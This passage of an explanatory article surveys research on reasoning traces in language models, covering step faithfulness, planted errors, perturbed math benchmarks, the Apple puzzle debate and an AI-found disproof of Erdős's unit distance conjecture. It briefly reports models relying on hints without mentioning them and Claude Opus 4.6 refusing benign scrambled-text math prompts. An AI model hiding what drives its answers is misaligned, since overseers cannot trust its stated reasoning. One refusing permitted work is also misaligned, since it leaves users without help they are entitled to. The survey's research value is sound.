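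When Zeng and colleagues put up to three of R1's traces in the prompts of two ordinary models, the models' moves on MATH-500 became steadily more like R1's, but their accuracy did not consistently rise. The comparison of moves ignores content, so a student could score well by making the same kinds of move as R1 with false statements.

### Steps that don't affect the answer

A model's resemblance to its teacher doesn't show whether it uses what it writes. The faithfulness of traces had been in doubt since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that models could rely on hints or biases without mentioning them. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from Northeastern University and Berkeley, examined traces one step at a time to see which steps affect the answer.

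They cut the trace off just after a step, add the words "The final result is," and measure the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full trace. Then they alter the numbers in the step slightly and measure again. If $y^*$ is the answer, $c$ the earlier steps, $s$ the step and $s'$ its altered version, the difference is

$$N = P(y^* \mid c, s) - P(y^* \mid c, s')$$

They also repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, which they write here as $c'$ in place of $c$:

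$$S = P(y^* \mid c', s) - P(y^* \mid c', s')$$

$N$ is large if the answer depends on the step even when everything before it is right. $S$ is large if the step can lead the model to the answer even when everything before it is wrong. The step's score is the average of their absolute values, $(|N|+|S|)/2$.

Suppose a model works out that two cans of three tennis balls hold six, adds Roger's five to get 11, and then checks that 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. Changing the check to 12 might have no effect because the model already has its answer, so $N$ would be near zero. But if the earlier lines wrongly gave 12, a correct check might raise the probability of 11 from 0.2 to 0.7. $S$ would be 0.5 and the score 0.25. If the model still answered 12 despite the correct check, $S$ would also be near zero, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues would call the check decorative.

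A step counts as decorative when its score is 0.005 or less. In the current version of the study, which includes models from 2026, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super, the best of the models compared. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, though some were checks. The steps that a 7-billion-parameter R1 student wrote on AIME problems had an average score of around 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

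The method probably undercounts useful steps. It makes the model answer immediately, so a step that sets up an equation for use ten lines later may seem to do nothing. It also works by altering numbers, so it isn't well suited to a step that only states a plan. Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe their score as an approximate probe, mainly suited to mathematics.

Even so, the scores identify steps that a model can do without. Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces, but its accuracy dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

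They also found a direction in the models' internal activity that affects whether a step gets used. One test used MATH problems that the R1 student had answered correctly despite an altered step. Pushing its activity in this direction while it read the step led to a wrong answer in about half of these cases, compared with 2% for a push in a random direction. So the student had been able to disregard the false step, and the push made it use the step. The same method also worked on some checks that models had written correctly and then ignored, recovering the right answer in about 51% of those cases at best.

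Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer a model would give if stopped after each step. The answer typically changed several times and then became fixed, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace. Stopping once the answer was fixed shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that larger models and models in thinking mode do better mainly because they already strongly favor the right answer before the first written step.

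### Why an unnecessary step can still be useful

Even if a third or more of a trace can be deleted without changing the answer, those steps may still be useful. A check, whether by a model or a person, changes the answer only when it finds a mistake. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 problems right before checking, and its checks fix eight of the ten mistakes. Accuracy rises to 98%, but a test that deletes the check from one trace at a time would make it look unnecessary in the other 92.

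Traces also contain repeated information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. If a trace contains the same result twice, deleting either copy does no harm, but deleting both might. The pruning experiment partly avoids this problem because it removed half the steps at once. But the researchers chose those steps after seeing the whole trace and the answer. A model partway through a problem doesn't have that information, so it can't yet identify which steps it will need.

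Training on shortened traces is a better test of whether the deleted steps are useful in general. Zhao, Sun and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 76% to 87% while its traces shrank from 349 tokens to 279. (The paper reports a 66% reduction on MATH, but the traces shrank by only a third, to about 67% of their former length.) Many of the deleted steps were therefore generally unnecessary on problems of this difficulty. Harder problems, where first attempts fail more often, would be a more demanding test.

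### Planting errors in a solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, also tested dependence on steps. They gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. In some versions they planted a wrong calculation, changed the units, added a false claim about what the problem's author thinks, cut out steps, or added irrelevant ones. Each test used 100 problems.

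The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost or gained compared with an undamaged start.

| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed units | False claim | Missing steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
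| DeepSeek V3.2 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of his buttons. The planted line gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini took half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the planted line listed Carmen's money as $89 instead of $33. Gemini 3 Flash identified the mistake, labeled it a typo and calculated the correct total. Mistral Large also got that problem right. It wrote that it would look for mistakes and recalculated everything, but it never identified the wrong line.

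These results complicate the idea that dependence on written steps is a sign of reasoning. GPT-4o mini's answer was wrong because it depended completely on the step. Gemini's answer did not change, so a test of the answer alone would suggest that Gemini had ignored the step, although it had checked and rejected it. Distinguishing a model that checked a step from one that never used it requires examining what the model writes next, which would not help if the model corrected the step silently.

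The small losses from missing steps are also easy to misread. The damaged solutions broke off and ended with "Therefore, the answer is:" to make the model answer at once. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy on this test, but in one published example it wrote out the missing steps anyway, so its score doesn't show that it could have answered correctly without them. Ministral 3B answered at once in one case and was wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that the losses from changed units are partly an artifact, because the answer's unit isn't specified in many of the questions.

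The problems were short and easy for the stronger models, which could probably have solved them from the question alone. The models were also continuing a solution that someone else had started. A model may rely less on arithmetic it didn't write than on its own, or may rely on it more because it came with the question, and this experiment can't show which.

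## Tests on altered and harder problems

Aravindan and Kejriwal planted errors in solutions that models then had to finish. Other researchers change the problem itself, because a model can score high on a well-known test for several reasons. It may have worked out the answers, seen the questions and solutions in its training data (known as contamination), or found a shortcut. Quanta Magazine reports that Santa Fe Institute researchers found reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

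*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports a possible sign of contamination in the AIME. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with counterparts that don't write long traces. With equal token budgets and repeated attempts, both kinds of model solved about the same share of MATH-500. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. The wider gap could mean that the 2025 exam needs more reasoning, or that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which favors the second explanation. The evidence is weak, because different students sit the exam each year and it has few problems.

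The R1 students' best-known scores are on the 2024 AIME, so they may be somewhat inflated. But Hu and colleagues' student kept its lead on the 2025 exam, which took place after DeepSeek released R1.

Researchers can make recall less useful by changing a problem's names and numbers while keeping its steps, or by lengthening the problem according to a known rule. The Tower of Hanoi suits the second approach. The player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles that number, but the method stays the same.

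### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, another study from Apple, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, making 50 versions of the test. They also lengthened questions by adding clauses. One question gives the price of a phone call as $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. An added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and another gives a 25% discount on bills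 over $10. A separate set, which includes the kiwi problem, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

The table shows percentage scores for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
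| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They write that every model did worse when the names and numbers in the problems changed, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini did slightly better, and GPT-4o scored about the same.

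Most of the drops from new names and numbers are also small enough to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original one, treating the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the original score is itself an estimate from only 100 questions. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 3.4\%$$

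for Gemma 2 9B. With a test that allows for this, the drops are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions and don't think extensive significance testing adds much to their main argument.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much scores varied between the 50 versions, by over 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But a model with a 79% chance of getting each question right would vary by about as much, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points compared with the measured 3.0. The variation shows that the model can solve a question with one set of numbers and fail it with another, but its average score already implied that.

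For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, which could indicate contamination. But the 21 results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would score higher on them even without contamination.

None of these objections explains the effect of the irrelevant clause. Phi-3-mini lost over 60 points and o1-preview lost 15. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without the clause made little difference to most of them. But some of the clauses are easy to misread. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation, and a person might well do the same, because people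 used to school problems expect every number to matter.

The effect of extra clauses depended heavily on the model. Gemma 2 9B's score fell 11 points with the first extra clause and another 26 with the second, while o1-preview's did not fall. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Phi model on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it did slightly better on such problems but worse on problems with two. They suggest that more training data won't improve reasoning. One small model is limited evidence for that, but Magister and colleagues' student model also failed on problems longer than those it was trained on.

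### Newer models on the same questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested four models on the same 100 questions. None is a current frontier model, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are newer than any model in the Apple study. A language model rewrote the questions in several ways and at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks removed rewrites that changed the meaning, leaving 4,473 tests.

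The table gives scores in percent. Except in the first row, correct answers count for more when the rewrite changed more of the text.

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
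| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two newer models. GPT-4o mini, which was in both studies, lost about 20 points, compared with nearly 40 in the Apple study, so the new distractions were probably somewhat milder. But its loss was still large enough that an easier test can't fully explain the newer models' results. The weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues considered fundamental had largely disappeared in o4-mini, at least on grade-school problems.

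All four models did worse when the question came with conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore part of the task. This may not be a failure of reasoning, because a model that follows a bad instruction may still be able to solve the problem.

Golsefid also made some questions impossible to answer. The models flagged missing information at least 92% of the time. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at solving problems, flagged impossible premises 47% of the time. GPT-4o mini graded all these responses, including its own, so the exact figures are uncertain.

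Models do worse when a problem is changed to require a different method than when only its numbers change. Huang et al. (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered competition problems so that the original solution no longer worked. o1-mini's accuracy fell by 16.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by 12.9%. Huang et al. describe this as a new form of memorization, in which a model applies a learned technique without checking that it fits. The altered problems may also be harder, which could explain some of the drop.

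### Competition problems in disguise

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the text of the 2024 AIME problems in 13 ways that a short program can undo, without changing the mathematics. Some rewrites reverse the order of the words or the letters in each word. Others replace terms with their opposites and supply a glossary, alternate the letters of two problems, or write the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it.

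Average accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, and 55% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. But these averages combine several kinds of failure.

Claude Opus 4.6 also fell by 41.7%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Its average is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

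Other models may have failed because they reached the 32,000-token limit. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B got nothing right and averaged 27,000 tokens, so many of its responses must have been cut off. Qwen3-30B more clearly got the answers wrong. On text that snaked up and down the columns, it scored about 1% but averaged 13,000 tokens, so most of its responses ended before the limit.

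A wrong answer may reflect trouble reading the altered text rather than a failure of mathematical reasoning. Language models have difficulty working with single letters because their tokens often cover whole words. The models generally did well on glossaries and double negatives, which keep words whole, and the open models did worst when letters were scattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked along the columns, though the mathematics was the same. Golikov and colleagues call the rewrites trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they don't report testing any people.

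A high score doesn't rule out recall either, because once a model has unscrambled a 2024 AIME problem, it has the original text and could remember the answer. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a model can follow an unfamiliar procedure accurately than of whether it has memorized the solutions.

One of the eight models is an R1 student, the Llama version with 70 billion parameters. It and Qwen3-30B both scored 0% when the letters of two problems alternated and when the text zigzagged across several rows. The gap between this student and the frontier models is very large, but it can't be attributed to distillation, because GPT-5.4 is over a year newer and differs from the student in much more than how it learned to reason.

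Golikov and colleagues also ran a test without scrambling. They gave the models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for all five open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well. They attribute the drop to the standard attention mechanism, which keeps all of the model's earlier work available, and call this a fundamental limit. The success of two models makes that doubtful, unless their developers have changed the mechanism. Still, the result suggests that a model's earlier writing can interfere with its later reasoning, which matters for long traces in general.

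### Longer puzzles

In their main experiment, Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi. Another involved rearranging stacks of blocks, and a third involved swapping two rows of checkers, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves with $n$ checkers on each side. In the fourth, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A program checked every move. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each attempted every puzzle size 25 times.

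On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 followed the same pattern as R1.

The traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but shortened near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on a wrong solution early and never corrected it.

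Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same sizes. The researchers take this as evidence of a deep weakness in following logical steps. Since the models failed even when given the method, their collapse on these two puzzles doesn't show that they can't find one.

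Small errors can cause a sudden collapse, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about emergence. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. It did slightly worse without the randomness, scoring 0% at eight disks compared with 18.2% before. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but a model that always picks the most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

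A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results very well either. Failed solutions for eight disks typically went wrong around move 40. At that rate, many attempts at the five-disk puzzle would fail too, since it takes 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. The models apparently made more errors per move as the puzzles grew.

The River Crossing result is the hardest to explain by solution length. The puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, typically going wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models were trained on few of them. If so, the models depended on familiar examples. River Crossing also takes more searching than the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move. A model that applies this rule doesn't need to search, so the Tower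 of Hanoi can be easier even though, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, a 255-move puzzle has far more possibilities to search than an 11-move one.

### The replies to Apple

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the researcher Alex Lawsen replied that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to produce long answers. He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to VentureBeat, the comment argues that a Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes over 32,000 moves, more than the models could write out. It adds that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple counted the models' answers as failures. VentureBeat also reports that when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi moves, rather than the moves themselves, the models succeeded with far more disks.

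Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in Apple's revised paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result still holds, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves and fit easily within the limit. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable.

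The short program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point about letting models use tools. They add that a teacher who asks a student to do an integral by hand wants to see whether the student understands it, which a computer's answer wouldn't show. But writing out 255 moves by hand without a mistake isn't a good test of understanding either.

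Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue." The article includes no test results to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the experiment. Given how much models have improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he is probably right that the newest ones would get further.

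Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of the study on incorrect traces, has a different explanation. He thinks Apple found what he calls the inference horizon, the limit of how far a model's training lets it follow steps. He thinks more examples and better rewards have extended that limit in newer models, but that most of the time these models probably haven't learned the underlying algorithm. Both men would expect a new model to solve eight disks, so repeating the experiment at the original sizes couldn't settle their disagreement. Researchers would need puzzles large enough to test whether the new models also collapse, and whether they do so well before they run out of space.

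### Predicting which answers will break

If some correct answers are fragile, it would be useful to know which ones before rewriting the problem. A 2026 competition, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, set this as its task. The organizers take problems that a model always solves and rewrite them in seven ways. If $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on the original problem and $a_\phi$ its accuracy on rewrites of type $\phi$, its largest drop is

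$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi)$$

An answer counts as robust if $\Delta$ is at most 0.10 and spurious if it is at least 0.25. If a model always solves the original problem but solves 95% of the reworded versions and 70% of another type, $\Delta$ is 0.30, so its answer is spurious.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026), Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues described a method that uses a problem's difficulty to predict whether a model's answer is robust. They measured how many tokens a reference model wrote on each of 497 olympiad problems. For each model they tested, they trained a linear formula to predict that length from the model's internal activity as it read the problem. They classified the answer as robust if the predicted length was short. This was correct in 28 of 34 labeled cases, compared with 24 for a rule based on question length and 18 for a fixed guess for each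 model.

The rule doesn't hold for every set of problems. Given one robust and one spurious case picked at random, the method rated the robust one as easier 88% of the time on the competition's problems, but only 35% of the time on problems from the MATH data set, where the harder problems tended to be more robust. Ishraq and colleagues think this is mostly because the labels there depended on a different type of rewrite. The samples are small, and they had chosen the direction of the rule after looking at the same 34 cases.

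Their findings about the labels are more useful for the dispute about reasoning. They compared four small models, including an 8-billion-parameter student of the updated R1. When two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. In this small sample, fragility depended more on the problem than on the model, and there is no sign that distillation had made the student fragile in a way the other models were not.

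Adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem caused wrong answers more often than any other rewrite. It was also the only rewrite that changed the correct answer, since the model should then report that there is no solution. Rewording, typos and other surface changes rarely affected answers on olympiad problems, though this result comes from only seven problems. In a separate test on contradictory competition problems, one small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, identified the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Another, Qwen3.5-4B, reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of its attempts.

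This agrees with Golsefid's result on impossible premises, and it is a more specific weakness than a general inability to reason. These models can often carry out a solution under surface changes, but they don't check whether the question makes sense. A model that gives the original answer may have memorized it, or may have solved the problem without using the extra premise. Ishraq and colleagues found slight support for memorization. Qwen3.5-4B detected fewer contradictions in problems whose wording was more predictable to it, but the link was weak, and weaker still among problems of similar length.

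### What people would do

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a grade-school student who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed, but they don't report testing any students. VentureBeat's reporter also criticized the lack of a human comparison in the Apple puzzle tests, and other critics noted that people falter on long puzzles too, especially without pen and paper. Many people would lose their place in a 255-move solution, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason.

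*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 149 variants of 25 famous riddles and logic puzzles, each changed so that the well-known answer is wrong. The models, released by May 2025, were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants, often giving the famous answer with confidence. Difficulty can't explain this, since the changes often made the puzzles trivial. This is good evidence that these models relied on recall for famous riddles, but recall is also most likely there because the web is full of their solutions.

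The kind of mistake a model makes is therefore more informative than how far its accuracy drops. A model that gives the stock answer to a changed riddle has probably remembered it. The model that counted 185 kiwis can't have remembered that number from the original question, which had no small kiwis to subtract. It misread the problem but did the arithmetic correctly, most likely because it habitually uses every number it is given, as do people who have done a lot of school mathematics.

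## Results on problems that had been unsolved

A model can't recall a finished solution to a problem that nobody has solved, whereas rewriting a benchmark question only makes recall less useful. For an open problem, the training data contain at most the pieces of a solution that mathematicians have already published. Luck is also less of a concern when the answer is a proof, because a reader or a program can check each step, while a model can reach a correct number through errors that cancel out.

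In 2026, large frontier models began solving previously unsolved problems. Models of this kind serve as teachers in distillation, so their success is relevant to whether teachers have any reasoning to pass on.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With five points, the maximum is seven. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large $n$, so mathematicians study how fast it grows with $n$. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

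Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, a newsletter article, illustrates this with the number 25, which equals both $0^2+5^2$ and $3^2+4^2$. If neighboring points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edge is one unit from 12 others instead of four. The best spacings give about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs one unit apart, where $C$ is a constant. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

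In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The proof gave no value for $\delta$, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The gain is tiny for ordinary $n$, since $n^{0.014}$ only reaches 10 when $n$ is about $10^{71}$. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is about $n^{4/3}$, so the exact growth rate remains open.

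### How the proof works

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers. Among these numbers, 5 factors into $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 into $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair gives $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$, which point in different directions but both have length $\sqrt{65}$. Using more primes that split like this gives more directions but requires a bigger grid.

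The model kept a fixed set of $t$ primes and changed the number system instead. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gives the argument in full. In a system of size $f$, each prime splits into $f$ pairs of factors, so there are $2^{tf}$ ways to take one from each pair. These choices fall into at most $H^f$ classes, for some constant $H$, and comparing choices in the same class produces numbers of absolute value 1. The set $U$ of such numbers therefore satisfies

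$$|U| \ge \frac{2^{tf}}{H^f} = e^{\gamma f}, \qquad \gamma = t\log 2 - \log H$$

The numbers in $U$ belong to a grid in $f$ complex dimensions. The proof takes the grid points inside a bounded window and keeps only one coordinate of each, which leaves $n$ distinct points in the plane. If $\nu$ is the number of pairs one unit apart, then

$$\nu \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,e^{\gamma f/2} \quad\text{and}\quad n \le e^{Bf}, \quad\text{so}\quad \nu \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{1+\gamma/(2B)}$$

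where $B$ doesn't depend on $f$. The exponent beats 1 by a fixed amount as long as $\gamma$ is positive and suitable number systems exist for larger and larger $f$. Methods that go back to Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s supply them.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues confirmed the result and published a shorter proof. Sawin had noticed that the proof needs only one prime, so the model's version was more complicated than necessary. *Beyond the Library* (2026) translated the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and assumed only two earlier theorems.

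### What is public about the model's working

OpenAI published both the prompt and the model's final answer. Another AI system wrote the prompt, which contains the problem, a request for a proof or a disproof, and a warning that partial progress won't count. It doesn't mention number theory or hint at whether the answer is a proof or a disproof. The model's answer then went to an AI grading pipeline, and people examined it only after the pipeline had reported high confidence.

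Less is public about the trace. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with help from another OpenAI model. Alon and colleagues quote a passage that suggests extremal arrangements might need enormously complicated algebraic numbers and ends, "Number fields deserve a closer look." One of them, Arul Shankar, says that most of the trace is a search for a counterexample. The search moves quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then becomes methodical once it reaches the one that works.

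Shankar's description sounds like a mathematician at work, but a summary can make a search look tidier than it was. Outsiders also cannot change a step in the reasoning and see whether the proof changes, as researchers have done with open models. The unit distance result is therefore strong evidence of performance but provides very little evidence about dependence or faithfulness.

### Guidance, software and repeated attempts

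Human guidance is the easiest rival explanation to set aside, because the prompt is public and contains no help. However, people chose the problem and rewrote the proof afterwards.

Another possible explanation is the software surrounding the models. Subbarao Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, both told Quanta Magazine that leading models often work well because ordinary programs guide and verify their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean. OpenAI says that the model behind its unit distance proof was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no system for searching through proof strategies. If that is accurate, surrounding software doesn't explain the proof, but the only evidence is the company's own account.

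After the discovery, OpenAI measured how often the model solves the problem. According to Understanding AI, it succeeds about half the time at the largest token budget, so the discovery was not a rare success that a checker picked out of many failed attempts.

A single long trace can also contain many attempts, as in the Game of 24, where each attempt is easy to check. But the model has to do much of the mathematics to tell whether an idea about number fields will work, and according to OpenAI, no checker was involved until the answer was finished.

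Selection among problems remains a concern. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced this success without saying how many of the others it had failed to solve. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, warns that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Rybin estimates in *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* that GPT-5.5 Pro solves only 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. Someone who tried it once on each of 1,000 such problems would expect about four successes, and if they published only those, the model would look far more reliable than it is.

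### Recombining known methods

The published details support one rival explanation, that the model combined existing methods. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to earlier papers, and Wood thinks the model's proof should have credited some of them. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." According to MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, the model succeeded because it assumed Erdős was wrong and kept trying known approaches until one worked.

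The combination was still hard to find. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and let the grid grow. Every such system gives Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The bound improves only when the number system itself keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered this approach, but such constructions are slow to work through and often fail, and he made no progress.

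Timothy Gowers offers a way to think about how hard it was. Suppose an expert could finish the proof in time $t$ after receiving a hint of $k$ bits. Without the hint, the expert could try all $2^k$ possible hints, so a rough measure of difficulty is

$$2^k + t$$

Going from a 10-bit hint to a 40-bit hint raises the number of possibilities from about 1,000 to about a trillion. The hints for this proof would include suggestions to look for a counterexample and to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the list an expert would need for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem.

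Two later results fit his guess. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central approach without internet access. It worked inside software that ran 15 rounds of exploration and carried partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. But the researchers already knew a counterexample existed, and they describe the resulting draft as pursuing a bound, which is weaker than saying it proves one.

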